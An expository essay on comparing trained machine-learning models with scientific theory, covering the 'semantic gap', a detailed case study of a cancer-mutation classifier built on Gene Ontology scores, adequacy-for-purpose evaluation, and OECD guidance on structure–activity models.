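# Assessing Trained Machine-Learning Models Against Scientific Knowledge

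## The gap between a trained model and the theory of a field

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data, usually to make predictions. Biologists use such models to work out the shapes of proteins, dermatologists to classify skin lesions, and psychiatric researchers to look for signs of disorder in brain scans. A model can predict well without its users knowing what it has learnt from the data or whether that bears any relation to what the field already knows. Scientists can find out through post hoc assessment, in which they examine the model after training, put what it has learnt into the terms of their field and compare the result with the domain theory, meaning the field's established concepts, laws, mechanisms and findings.

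### What training produces

Training starts from a collection of examples. Each example is a list of features, which are numbers describing one case (a patient's age, the brightness of a pixel), and in the commonest set-up, supervised learning, it comes with the correct answer. The modeller chooses a family of functions, for instance a neural network, in which layers of simple units each add up their weighted inputs and pass the sum through a fixed curve. The weights begin at more or less arbitrary values. A loss function then measures how far the network's answers lie from the correct ones. A common choice is the mean squared error,

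$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - m_w(x_i)\bigr)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the feature list of example $i$, $y_i$ its correct answer and $m_w(x_i)$ the network's answer under the weights $w$. The computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The procedure is gradient descent. At the end the weights stay fixed, and the function they define is what scientists usually mean by "the model".

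The fitted parameters of a very simple model are easy to interpret. If a straight line relates cancer risk to age, risk = *r* × age + *b*, then *r* is the rise in risk per year of life. A deep network may have thousands of features and millions of weights, with a nonlinear step at every layer, and no single weight can be interpreted the way *r* can.

### An epidemic modelled twice

The contrast is sharpest beside a model that scientists built from theory. The SIR model of epidemics divides a population of *N* people into the susceptible (*S*), the infected (*I*) and the removed (*R*), who have recovered or died. Three equations describe how the groups change:

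$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{S}{N}I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{S}{N}I - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

The infection rate β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The removal rate γ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. If γ is 0.2 per day, an infection lasts five days on average, and a doctor who has watched patients recover can judge whether that is about right. The form of the equations has a meaning too. No term moves anyone back into *S*, because the modellers assume that people who have had the disease are immune. They use data only to estimate β and γ.

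Now suppose someone fits a neural network to the daily case counts from the same epidemic, to forecast each day's count from the previous fourteen. It may well forecast better than the SIR model. Suppose the weight between the fifth input and the twelfth unit of the first layer is 0.37. Epidemiology has no quantity to compare with that number. If the modeller swapped the twelfth unit with the thirteenth, along with all their connections, every forecast would stay the same. A second training run from other starting values would probably produce different weights but much the same forecasts. The network may contain something that amounts to a recovery rate, but nobody can tell by looking at the weights.

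### Where the gap comes from

Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, call this a "structural semantic gap", meaning that the components of the model do not straightforwardly match the concepts of the field in which scientists want to use it. They trace the gap to the way people build such models. They call a step in model-building "theory-indifferent" when nobody needs to refer to the domain theory to carry it out, although modellers often consult the theory at such steps anyway.

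Their evidence is mostly that methods transfer easily between fields. Modellers can use the same loss function to predict cancer risk and a person's long-term income. Gradient descent requires only the slope of the loss. Even the hyperparameters, the choices that fix the family of functions before training, tend to depend on the format of the data. Modellers have used recurrent networks for sequences, whether of energy prices or brain signals, and convolutional networks for images, whether of pets or melanomas. Features used to be the exception, because researchers chose them using knowledge of their field. A researcher predicting psychiatric disorders from brain scans would measure cortical thickness, for example, because neuroscience gave reason to think that it mattered. A convolutional network instead constructs its own features from the pixels by sliding small grids of learned weights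 across the image, and those features may mean nothing to a neuroscientist.

All this makes machine-learning models resemble what philosophers of science call phenomenological models, though Termine and colleagues do not claim that the two are the same. To build a phenomenological model, a scientist starts from measurements, describes them in any convenient mathematical form, and changes that form until it fits, without needing theory to justify each change. The model is meant to predict, not to explain. For example, a physicist might pick a general distribution and vary its parameters until it matches a set of cosmic-ray showers.

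A model built without consulting theory can still contain theory. Biological databases classify their entries in the terms biologists use, because biologists would otherwise find them useless, and a model trained on those entries inherits the classification. The paper calls this "theory-infection". It describes the infection as asymptomatic because the engineer who trains the model doesn't use the inherited theory and may be unaware of it.

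Scientists need to draw explicitly on domain theory once they want to use a model for more than prediction. Termine and colleagues use the term "theory-aid" for the way people in a field draw on its theory to interpret a model and direct its use. They say this typically takes the form of a post hoc assessment, in which domain experts ask what the model has learnt and whether it matters to their science. For molecular biology, they adopt the philosopher Lindley Darden's account of theory as a store of accepted components from which members of a field construct explanations. These components include entities such as genes, enzymes and RNA molecules, as well as ready-made assemblies such as the ribosome. An assessment in molecular biology therefore compares the model with a vocabulary of things and processes, whereas an epidemiologist might compare it with an equation. Termine and colleagues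 give only one worked example, a classifier of cancer mutations that its makers related to a standard catalogue of gene functions, which is weak support for a claim about what is typical. They also acknowledge that they are vague about the further uses an assessment makes possible, suggesting only that it could help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments.

The paper changed in later versions, which matters to anyone citing it. In an August 2025 draft under the same title, Termine, Ratti and Facchini keep theory-indifference and theory-infection but drop theory-aid. They also set aside the use of models, explaining that they largely agree with other philosophers that a model would be irrelevant to science without categories from the field. *Synthese* published the article in February 2026, and the abstract of Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2026) again presents model-building as mostly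 indifferent to domain theory and the finished model as theory-laden in a weak sense.

### Whether modellers can do without theory

Many philosophers think that the account understates how much theory goes into building a model. *The importance of expert knowledge in big data and machine learning* (Hansen and Quinon 2023) examines a well-known 2017 study in which a network learned to classify skin lesions from about 130,000 photographs labelled by dermatologists, and did so roughly as accurately as dermatologists. The images covered 2,032 types of lesion, many of them too rare to learn from, so the researchers used a medical taxonomy to group them into 757 classes. They enlarged the training set by rotating the pictures and flipping them vertically, which makes sense only to someone who knows that lesions, unlike faces, have no right way up. They then compared the network's performance with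 that of more than twenty dermatologists. Hansen and Quinon conclude that expert knowledge is necessary for defining the problem, creating and cleaning the data, and testing the result, and in some cases for designing the network.

Andrews (2024), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues more generally that no data are free of theory, because to measure anything a scientist must already have decided that the phenomenon exists, what sort of quantity it is and what to leave out. Andrews also argues that no method of learning from examples can succeed on every possible problem; each works because its built-in assumptions suit the problem. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) extends Andrews's argument to the people who interpret models, whose own theory affects every stage of their work, from framing the problem to reading the result.

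The argument from built-in assumptions proves less than it may seem to. A convolutional network assumes, roughly, that a pattern means the same wherever it appears in a picture, but that assumption is about images and does not come from dermatology. The argument about measurement is harder to dismiss. Termine and colleagues accept that theory shapes the data but deny that preparing data is part of building the model. They point out that different people usually do the two jobs and that one dataset can serve many models. Researchers have used dSprites, a standard set of test images, in more than 150 publications. Termine and colleagues answer the remaining arguments by saying that modellers may bring in theory but need not. They imagine a network, "Netty", trained to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain images. An engineer who knows nothing about knees could retrain it on knee scans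 to detect arthritis, adjusting it at most for image format. By contrast, economists who borrowed the SIR model to study financial contagion first had to assume that financial risk spreads as a disease does.

The Netty thought experiment leaves out the human work of preparing data, which the skin-lesion study shows. Someone has to label the knee scans and decide which distortions of them are harmless, and in the skin-lesion study the people who trained the network also did much of the sorting of the data. Much of the disagreement is over where model-building begins. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) grants that machine learning works without hand-made features, but adds that it does so partly because people construct datasets in which such methods can find patterns. The parties also disagree about what counts as success. The 2025 draft measures it by accuracy on new cases drawn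 from the same distribution as the training data. This doesn't show whether a model built without theory will still work when conditions change, and for that case the authors leave open whether modellers should use more theory.

Both sides have to account for AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 its second version beat all its rivals by a wide margin in CASP, the field's regular prediction contest. Its designers put biology and physics into nearly every part of it. Hansen and Quinon recount that the designers trained it on structures biologists had collected over fifty years, and gave it an alignment of sequences from evolutionarily related proteins along with each input sequence. The alignment helps because amino acids that change together over evolution are often in contact in the folded protein. One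 module updates a table of relations between pairs of amino acids. These relations should behave like distances in space, so the designers based the updates on the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. Andrews adds that the loss function penalised violations of the known geometry of chemical bonds.

Termine and colleagues concede all of this and call AlphaFold an example of what modellers can do, not of what they must do. Strictly speaking, the reply holds, but it is a poor defence of theory-indifference for a biologist with a protein to study. When AlphaFold's developers removed components one at a time, they found that many different ones contributed to its accuracy. A network without them would still have been a model, but a worse one. AlphaFold does not refute the semantic gap either. The triangle inequality has a plain meaning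 because people wrote it into the network, but its presence does not give meaning to the weights that training produced. Hansen and Quinon themselves say that we learn nothing from AlphaFold about why proteins fold as they do.

Some researchers want to make the use of theory systematic. *From Specification to Architecture* (2026) proposes a "theory compiler", a program that would take a formal statement of a domain theory, including its symmetries and conserved quantities, and derive a network and loss function that ensure every output obeys the theory. Such a program would be useful only if ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, which is the claim in the 2024 account that best withstands the dispute. The other side's argument also has a practical consequence for post hoc assessment. Anyone who finds that a model agrees with the theory has to ask how much of that theory its makers or data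 curators had already built in.

### Reliability, faithfulness and plausibility

Discussions of post hoc assessment easily confuse three properties. A model is reliable to the extent that its predictions match what happens in the cases for which people use it. An explanation of the model is faithful to the extent that it correctly describes what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it fits what people in the field already believe. An expert who compares an explanation with the domain theory directly assesses only its plausibility, and needs separate evidence to judge its faithfulness and the model's reliability.

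A hypothetical network forecasts a hospital's daily influenza admissions from the number of new infections in the town and the day of the week. It is trained over a quiet winter, when infections barely change but admissions dip every weekend, so it relies almost entirely on the day of the week. Its forecasts are good, so it is reliable for that winter. One analyst reports that the network relies on infections. An epidemiologist finds this report plausible, but it is unfaithful to how the network works. Another analyst reports that the network uses almost nothing but the day of the week. This report is faithful, but the epidemiologist finds it absurd. Then an epidemic raises infections fourfold, and the forecasts stay at their earlier level. The network is no longer reliable, although the first report is still plausible and the second is still faithful.

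## A worked case: a cancer-mutation classifier and the Gene Ontology

The classifier that Termine and colleagues use to illustrate post hoc assessment predicts whether a small change in a protein contributes to cancer. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a missense variant is a change in a gene that replaces one amino acid with another. Everyone carries such variants, and most are harmless. Tumours accumulate many more, but only some of these, called drivers, help the tumour's cells multiply, while the rest are called passengers. Testing every variant in a laboratory would take too long, so Capriotti and Altman (2011), in *A new disease-specific machine learning approach*, trained this classifier to distinguish cancer-causing variants from neutral ones.

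### The classifier and its results

Capriotti and Altman took 3,163 driver variants in 74 proteins from a collection that other researchers had compiled, largely from sequenced tumours. They added the same number of neutral variants, chosen at random from fairly common ones with no known link to disease. They described each variant by 51 numbers. Forty record which amino acid replaces which, and what kinds of amino acid lie within nine places on either side. Five come from an alignment of the protein with its evolutionary relatives and include a measure of conservation, meaning how little the position has changed. Evolution tends to preserve the positions that matter to how a protein works. Four are the output of PANTHER, an existing program that uses families of related proteins to estimate how likely a replacement is to do damage. The last two describe the function of the whole protein,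 and the dispute over this case is about them.

The classifier is a support vector machine. It treats the 51 numbers as the coordinates of a point and looks for the boundary that separates the two classes of training points with the widest margin. The training points that fix the boundary are the support vectors. A new variant $x$ gets the value

$$g(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, e^{-\gamma\lVert x_i-x\rVert^2}+b,$$

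where the sum runs over the support vectors $x_i$, and $y_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of $x_i$. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$. The exponential is close to 1 when two variants have similar numbers and close to 0 when they differ a lot, so the support vectors most like the new variant count for most. The program turns the result into a number between 0 and 1 and splits the classes at 0.5. The semantic gap is plain here, since biology has no concept that corresponds to a weight on an old variant.

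Capriotti and Altman tested the classifier by dividing the data into twenty parts and predicting each part after training on the other nineteen. They kept similar proteins in the same part so that the classifier was never tested on close relatives of the proteins it was trained on. It classified 93 per cent of the variants correctly. Its Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.86. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random cancer-causing variant higher than a random neutral one, was 0.98. The classifier did worse when they replaced half of the neutral variants with variants that cause other diseases. It misclassified 14 per cent of the negatives as cancer-causing, up from 7 per cent, and its accuracy fell to 90 per cent, its Matthews correlation to 0.79 and its AUC to 0.95.

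### From gene functions to a single number

The two remaining inputs come from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary biologists use to record what genes and their proteins do. Its three branches cover molecular functions (such as kinase activity, the attaching of phosphate groups to other molecules), biological processes (such as growth) and the parts of the cell where a protein is found. The terms form a hierarchy, so a protein assigned a narrow term is also assigned the broader ones above it. The December 2009 version had 30,304 terms, and Capriotti and Altman translated each protein's terms into a reduced set of 132 broad ones. Termine and colleagues treat the ontology as a formal version of Darden's store of components.

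One input is simply how many of the 132 terms the protein carries. The other is the Gene Ontology log-odds score, or LGO:

$$\mathrm{LGO}=\sum_{t}\log_2\frac{f_t(D)}{f_t(N)}.$$

The sum runs over the protein's terms $t$, where $f_t(D)$ is the frequency of the term among the cancer-causing variants and $f_t(N)$ is its frequency among the neutral ones. *KinMutRF*, an article on a classifier for kinase variants, defines the frequency in a similar score as the share of labelled variants whose protein carries the term. Capriotti and Altman add one to each count so that no term has a frequency of zero.

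Suppose a protein has two terms. Proteins with the first term contain 40 per cent of the cancer-causing variants and 10 per cent of the neutral ones, so the term contributes log₂(0.40/0.10) = +2. For the second term, the shares are 5 and 20 per cent, so it contributes log₂(0.05/0.20) = −2. The protein's score is the sum of these contributions, 0. A protein whose terms are all equally common in both classes would also score 0. Because the support vector machine receives only the sum, it could not distinguish the two proteins with this score.

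The score depends only on the protein, so every variant in the invented protein gets the same 0, whether it destroys the protein or has no effect. The counting rule also gives heavily studied proteins more influence. The 74 cancer proteins contribute about 43 variants each on average, but a protein with 300 catalogued variants would count 300 times towards the frequencies of its terms.

### What the term scores describe

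Capriotti and Altman score single terms as well as proteins. Growth scored 4.02 and kinase activity 3.30, so these terms were about sixteen and ten times as frequent among the cancer-causing variants as among the neutral ones. Termine and colleagues, who use this case as their example of theory-aid, read such scores as an evaluation of what the classifier has learnt, in a language biologists already use. They say the high-scoring terms make sense because experiments have linked those processes with cancer.

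This reading is wrong about the order of events. Capriotti and Altman calculated the scores from the training labels and the proteins' annotations, and then fed each protein's total to the support vector machine. *Dr. Cancer*, the help page of the classifier's web version, also lists the ontology score among the inputs. Growth would still have scored 4.02 if the trained classifier had guessed at random, or if no classifier had been trained. The term scores therefore compare the data with biological theory. Comparing the model with the theory requires something that training affects, such as the model's predictions.

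Capriotti and Altman are more careful on this point than their philosophical readers. They introduce the term scores as a way to understand why the method classifies well, but they draw a conclusion about proteins, that growth and kinase activity are over-represented among the cancer-related ones. *Improving the prediction of disease-related variants using protein three-dimensional structure* reports that researchers first used the score to annotate sets of cancer and non-cancer genes, not to interpret classifiers.

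Termine and colleagues also mistakenly list transporter activity, the movement of substances across membranes, among the terms that scored high for cancer. They found the supposed high score plausible for the same reason they gave for growth and kinase activity. But the term's score in the original paper is −7.77, which means it is more than 200 times as frequent among the neutral variants as among the cancer-causing ones. At most about fourteen of the 3,163 cancer-causing variants can lie in proteins with that term. An expert's assessment is a weak check if the expert can explain a result and its opposite equally well.

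It seems fair to count the table of term scores as part of the model, and one could defend their reading on that basis. The LGO has much the same form as a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that treats each clue as independent and adds up the log-odds. The table comes from the training data, so the 4.02 for growth is arguably a fitted parameter with a clear meaning, like the slope in a straight-line model of age and cancer risk. But Capriotti and Altman built that part of the model out of ontology terms, so it never had a semantic gap for an assessment to bridge. The gap is in the support vector machine, and the table doesn't show how the machine uses the total or the other 50 inputs.

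### How much the classifier depends on the ontology

Capriotti and Altman also trained two smaller classifiers, one on the two ontology inputs alone and one on the 45 inputs that describe the replacement, its neighbours and the alignment.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Two ontology inputs only | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Replacement, neighbours and alignment (45 inputs) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

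A classifier given only the ontology inputs does almost as well as the full classifier. The full classifier might still reach the same answers in another way, but the published figures give stronger evidence that it relies on these inputs. The two smaller classifiers disagreed on 38 per cent of the variants. Exactly one of them was right in each of those cases, and their overall accuracies imply that the ontology classifier was right in about 87 per cent of them. The full classifier was right in 88 per cent of the same cases, so it must have agreed with the ontology classifier in at least about three quarters of them. Because this evidence comes from the trained model's own predictions, it supports the view that the model relies heavily on the ontology inputs, though it can't show which functions matter.

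A classifier that gives the same answer for every variant in a protein got 92 per cent right, so very few of the variants can lie in proteins that contain a real mixture of both classes. The dataset therefore mostly tests whether a classifier can identify the proteins involved in cancer. The ontology inputs cannot help a biologist who already knows that a protein is involved and wants to know which of its variants are responsible. Some of the accuracy may also reflect how thoroughly biologists have studied each protein, since the number of terms is one of the two inputs and well-studied proteins tend to have more terms.

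*Predicting cancer-associated germline variations in proteins* (Martelli, Fariselli and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar classifier whose results allow a direct check. It was built to separate inherited variants that cause cancer from those that cause other diseases. Scores computed from the Gene Ontology gave an accuracy of 0.89 on their own, against a baseline of 0.84 for always answering "other disease". Adding the type of replacement raised it to 0.90. Only 20 of the 592 proteins contained variants of both kinds. The ontology scores are the same for every variant in a protein, so they were useless here, and the accuracy of the best classifier fell to 0.70. The sample is small, but it covers 763 variants, and it is the only part of the data in which a classifier needs information about the variant itself to do well.

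*Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* tests for this problem by comparing classifiers on genes whose known variants all have the same label and on genes with both labels. FATHMM, an older program, had a correlation of 0.327 on the single-label genes and 0.183 on the mixed ones, which suggests that it had partly learnt to recognise genes. Such programs often benefit from having seen other variants of the same gene during training. Capriotti and Altman ruled that out by keeping similar proteins together when dividing the data, but the ontology inputs cannot distinguish two variants of one protein, however the data are divided.

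### A test of the classifier itself

To test what the support vector machine has learnt about gene functions, an analyst would first retrain it without both ontology inputs, so that any link to a function has to come through the rest of the data. The analyst would then use it to classify variants in proteins unlike those it was trained on, and calculate how frequent each ontology term is in the two predicted classes.

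That comparison isn't enough if the classifier is accurate, because its predicted classes will closely match the true ones and show the same terms, whatever it relies on. Its errors are more informative. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 neutral variants lie in kinases, and that the classifier wrongly calls 60 of those 100 cancer-causing (60 per cent), but only 180 of the other 900 (20 per cent). All 1,000 variants are neutral, so their labels can't explain the difference. The classifier must have learned something in training that makes it more likely to call variants in kinases cancer-causing. If both rates were 24 per cent, this test would give no evidence that kinase activity affects the classifier's predictions, however high the term scored in the data.

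A difference in error rates wouldn't prove that the classifier has anything like the concept of a kinase. Kinases may have more highly conserved positions, in which case the difference should shrink when the analyst compares only variants at equally conserved positions. Errors also tend to cluster within proteins, so a single protein could account for the whole difference. With 132 terms, some will show a difference by chance, and biologists can find meaning even in random sets of genes.

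Capriotti and Altman already had most of what this test needs. Their classifier with 45 inputs used neither the ontology nor PANTHER, and it called about 950 neutral variants cancer-causing and missed about 1,330 cancer-causing ones. They don't report which terms the misclassified variants carried. Even if they did, the result would describe this 64-per-cent classifier and not the published one. In the published classifier, an excess of errors among high-scoring proteins would mostly confirm that it uses the score it receives.

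They did, however, make a small assessment of this kind for conservation. Across the whole dataset, cancer-causing variants lie at more conserved positions than neutral ones, with medians of 61.0 and 47.8 on their index. Among the variants on which the two smaller classifiers disagreed, the order is reversed, with medians of 48.8 for cancer-causing variants and 63.1 for neutral ones. The 45-input classifier got most of these cases wrong. It seems to have learnt to treat changes at conserved positions as dangerous, and to fail where that rule doesn't hold. Its makers had included conservation among its inputs, but training determined how the classifier used it. The pattern could also come from another input closely tied to conservation. Even so, this assessment comes much closer than the term scores to showing a biologist what a model has learnt.

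### What is left of the philosophers' account

The conservation result supports part of Termine and colleagues' general argument. A biologist can't interpret the support vector machine's weights, and can interpret the pattern in its errors only because biology has the concept of a conserved position. Their warning that post hoc assessment doesn't ensure reliability also holds. Growth and kinase activity make sense as cancer terms, but the score built from such terms can't identify the harmful variant within a protein.

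The claim that scientists typically use such an assessment to fit models into their field has less support, because it loses its only example. The ontology scores fit better under model-building, where Termine and colleagues hold that theory is optional. Capriotti and Altman used theory to construct an input, and the classifier without that theory or PANTHER was right only 64 per cent of the time. The philosophers also suggest that an assessment can help biologists form hypotheses. The term scores can do this, but the hypotheses would come from a table of labelled variants, not from machine learning. Termine and colleagues' 2025 draft leaves out the ontology and mentions the classifier only for its 0.5 cut-off, as an example of a choice that modellers make on technical grounds.

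## Deciding what the assessment is for

In a post hoc assessment, the assessor has to decide on the model's intended use before comparing anything with theory. The intended use is the scientific or practical question that the model's output should help to answer. Without it, nobody can tell which agreements with theory matter and which disagreements are harmless. For example, biologists who ask whether the cancer-mutation classifier is right to rely on its ontology score have to say whether they want it to recognise proteins involved in cancer or to find the harmful variants within one protein.

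### Adequacy for purpose

Philosophers of science call this way of judging models adequacy for purpose. In Wendy Parker's detailed account, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given kind of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. The kind of use covers the users, their method and their circumstances. A flood model with sound hydrology that takes a week to run is inadequate for issuing tomorrow's warning.

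The main alternative is to judge a model by how accurately and completely it represents the world. Parker (2024) points out in *Model Evaluation* that this choice affects whether evaluators need to examine anything besides the relation between the model and its target. Parker also lists the opacity of models among the obstacles to evaluation.

The purpose can include a condition on how the model succeeds. If a hospital wants forecasts of influenza admissions that are correct because the model accounts for the main causes, agreement with theory is part of the goal. If the hospital only wants correct forecasts, agreement with theory is at most evidence that the model will provide them, and the assessor has to ask how good that evidence is.

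Climate scientists already judge models by purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they used models from CMIP6, the sixth round of an international project that compares climate models. They gave some of these models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but did not do so for some other variables.

Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that the approach can fail when the people who generate data are not the people who use them. Wallis argues this for processed data, with an example from microbiome research, but the problem seems to apply to trained models too. Capriotti and Altman's classifier, for example, has a web version, and its makers can't know what every visitor wants from it. An assessor in their position can still state which uses the assessment covers and leave people with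 other uses to make their own assessments.

### One model, three uses

An invented example shows how much an assessment depends on what the model will be used for. A perfume company has trained a network on fragrance ingredients to predict from a molecule's structure whether a chemical causes skin allergy. Toxicologists know roughly how such allergies begin. The chemical, or something the skin turns it into, binds to proteins, and the immune system reacts to the altered proteins. Different families of chemicals bind in different ways. In the company's data, nearly all the sensitisers (the chemicals that cause the allergy) happen to be aldehydes, a family that includes the compounds behind the smells of cinnamon and lemon. An assessor finds that the network relies almost entirely on whether a molecule contains an aldehyde group. This partly agrees with theory, because aldehydes can bind to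 proteins, but it leaves out every other way of binding.

The company wants to screen more fragrance ingredients of the same sort, which is prediction within tested conditions. It tries the network on 1,000 of them, of which 100 are sensitisers. The network catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 30 of the 900 harmless chemicals, so it is right 96 per cent of the time. For this use, the company needs a test on enough chemicals like the ones it will screen, which it now has. It doesn't strictly need the network to agree with theory. Even if the assessor had found that the network relied on something no toxicologist could make sense of, the network would still have caught 90 of the 100 sensitisers. The comparison with theory is useful here mainly as a warning of where the network will stop working.

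A glue manufacturer then asks to use the network. Many glues contain acrylates or epoxides, which bind to proteins through other reactions and typically have no aldehyde group. Suppose 1,000 glue ingredients again include 100 sensitisers, but only 10 of these are aldehydes. The network will identify those 10 and miss the other 90. If it also flags 30 harmless chemicals, as before, its overall accuracy falls only to 88 per cent, even though it misses 90 per cent of the sensitisers. The manufacturer has no such test results yet, and has to judge from theory whether what the network learnt from perfumes will hold for glues. For that, the network would have to rely on something that causes allergy in both groups of chemicals, such as how readily a molecule reacts with proteins, and its predictions would have to change with that property roughly as theory predicts. Agreement with theory about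 aldehydes alone isn't enough to show this.

Finally, a toxicologist wants to know why some aldehydes cause much stronger allergies than others. The network gives nearly the same answer for all of them, so it can't help explain the difference, however well it screens perfumes. To help explain the mechanism, a network would need parts that correspond to steps in the process, and the toxicologist would need separate evidence that those steps occur in skin. The toxicologist would learn nothing new from a network that agreed completely with current theory. The most useful network would match the well-established steps but differ from the theory where the theory is less certain, in a way that an experiment could test.

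The same finding is therefore "adequate" for perfumes, "inadequate" for glues and "uninformative" about the mechanism. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (Roscher, Bohn and colleagues, 2019), a survey of machine learning in the natural sciences, similarly suggests that the explanation needed depends on its purpose. For regulatory purposes, it may be fine to explain a model through examples or influential features so that someone can check certain formal points, whereas scientists seeking new knowledge want understanding. The survey adds that "why did the model decide this?" needs a different answer from "why did it decide differently about these two similar cases?"

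### Relevance or evidence of error

People who carry out these assessments disagree about what they get from them. Termine and colleagues hold that an assessment tells experts how a model is relevant to their field. They deny that it is "an epistemic process", on the grounds that it does not ensure that the model is reliable, though they concede that it looks like a way of validating the model.

Roscher and colleagues, by contrast, call scientific consistency a "fundamental prerequisite" for reliable outcomes in science. By this they mean that a result is plausible and fits existing scientific principles. Modellers can design a model to produce only consistent results, or check the results afterwards and remove those that may be invalid. Roscher and colleagues don't insist on the first approach. They say a model that is free to give absurd answers may still give valuable ones, but nobody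 can guarantee that its answers will be consistent.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different things with theory. Roscher and colleagues compare a model's results, while Termine and colleagues compare what the model has learnt. A model can give sensible results without having learnt the science behind them, as with a network that forecasts influenza by looking only at the day of the week. But Termine and colleagues' argument also has a gap, because agreement with theory may still be evidence of reliability even though it doesn't guarantee it.

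For single predictions, probability theory gives a clear answer:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{mismatch})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{mismatch})}=\frac{P(\text{mismatch}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{mismatch}\mid\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}.$$

A mismatch with theory should lower confidence in a prediction if mismatches are more common among wrong predictions than among right ones. In the glue example, the network classifies 960 chemicals as harmless and is wrong about 90 of them, or 9 per cent. A toxicologist checks all 960 against a list of chemicals known to bind to proteins. Suppose the list includes 80 of the 90 missed sensitisers and 40 of the 870 harmless chemicals, since not everything that binds to proteins causes an allergy. Two thirds of the 120 predictions that conflict with theory are then wrong, compared with about 1 per cent of the 840 that fit it.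 Whenever a mismatch should lower confidence, a match should raise it, because right predictions are then more likely than wrong ones to fit the theory.

Removing every prediction that clashes with the check can discard more correct predictions than errors. Suppose the toxicologist runs the same check on the perfume ingredients, where the network was wrong about only 10 of the 880 chemicals it called harmless. If the check clashes with 9 of the 10 errors and again with 40 correct predictions, only 18 per cent of the clashes are errors. The company would do better to send all 49 chemicals to a laboratory than to discard 40 correct results to remove 9 wrong ones.

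A match between a model's prediction and scientific knowledge is stronger evidence for the model when a wrong prediction would have been less likely to match. A forecast that more people will be infected than live in the town must be wrong. But staying below that limit is almost no evidence that a forecast is right, because nearly all wrong forecasts stay below it too. Expert approval is no evidence if the experts could make sense of any result, as with transporter activity in the cancer case.

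A good test already reflects the effects of the features that a model relies on. Once the perfume company has tried its network on 1,000 representative chemicals, learning that the network relies on an odd feature should barely change the company's estimate of its accuracy on such chemicals. The odd feature matters more if the test was small, or if the test data share an accidental pattern with the training data. Roscher and colleagues describe a collection of skin images in which coloured patches appear only in pictures of benign lesions. A network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign, which will raise its score on a test that uses pictures from the same collection. Anyone who knows that the patch isn't part of the skin can see the problem. Other researchers trained a network on these images with a penalty for using features that people had marked as irrelevant, and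 obtained a more accurate model.

A match between a model's features and theory supports confidence about new conditions only if the explanation of the model is faithful and the theory says that the same relation holds there. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a November 2026 column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a failure of this kind at a medicine manufacturer. The company's tool read reports of deviations (departures from normal procedure) and rated their risk. It had been trained on data from a site that makes sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile". A reviewer at that site would probably have approved of this, since contamination of a sterile product can be dangerous. At a packaging site, the reports lacked those words, and the tool rated every deviation medium or low, including some that deserved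 a high rating. Quality staff approved each rating because it looked plausible, and the mistake came to light only when someone compared several months of ratings across sites.

Roscher and colleagues' survey offers little evidence of how well plausibility checks work in practice. They sort published methods into thirteen groups, only two of which include a check after training. Some of the checking in their examples, which come from turbulence and materials science, tests how well a model extrapolates, for instance to a flow with a geometry that was not in the training data. This is a direct test of reliability, and a stronger one than asking whether a result looks right. They also mention a psychological hazard. In a review of earlier experiments, people who had to explain how something might be true became more confident that it was, even when it was false. Experts who work out why a model's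 features make sense may well become overconfident in the same way.

Termine and colleagues are therefore wrong if they mean that comparing a model with scientific knowledge provides no evidence about its reliability. The fewer representative tests there are, the more we learn about reliability from the comparison.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators must take a position on this question because they decide whether a company may use a model's output in place of an experiment or a human inspection. They differ in how firmly they ask for a comparison with theory.

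Chemical regulators have long used structure–activity models, or (Q)SARs, which predict a property such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. In 2004 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, agreed that a model in regulatory use should be accompanied by five pieces of information: a defined endpoint (the property it predicts); an unambiguous algorithm; a defined domain of applicability; appropriate measures of fit, robustness and predictive power; and "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible". Only the last item is qualified, so regulators can accept a model that nobody can explain in chemical or biological terms.

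The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) turns these principles into checklists. Assessors "may require" the documentation to explain how the reasoning behind a model fits what scientists know about the property it predicts. For an equation-based model, this can mean stating what each input represents physically and how it relates to a mechanism. The OECD also expects the documentation to state whether the modellers chose their inputs to fit a mechanism or found an interpretation after the model was finished. An assessor can then tell whether any agreement with theory was built in.

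The OECD has a separate checklist for individual predictions, because even a valid model can produce unacceptable ones. This checklist treats mechanism as part of reliability, along with the model's overall performance and its performance on similar substances. In the OECD's example, a model predicts that a substance will not cause skin allergy, but the substance is known or expected to bind to proteins. The prediction then needs an additional explanation to support it. This is the same check as in the glue example, but the consequence is milder than removal. The OECD thus agrees with Roscher and colleagues on what a mismatch means.

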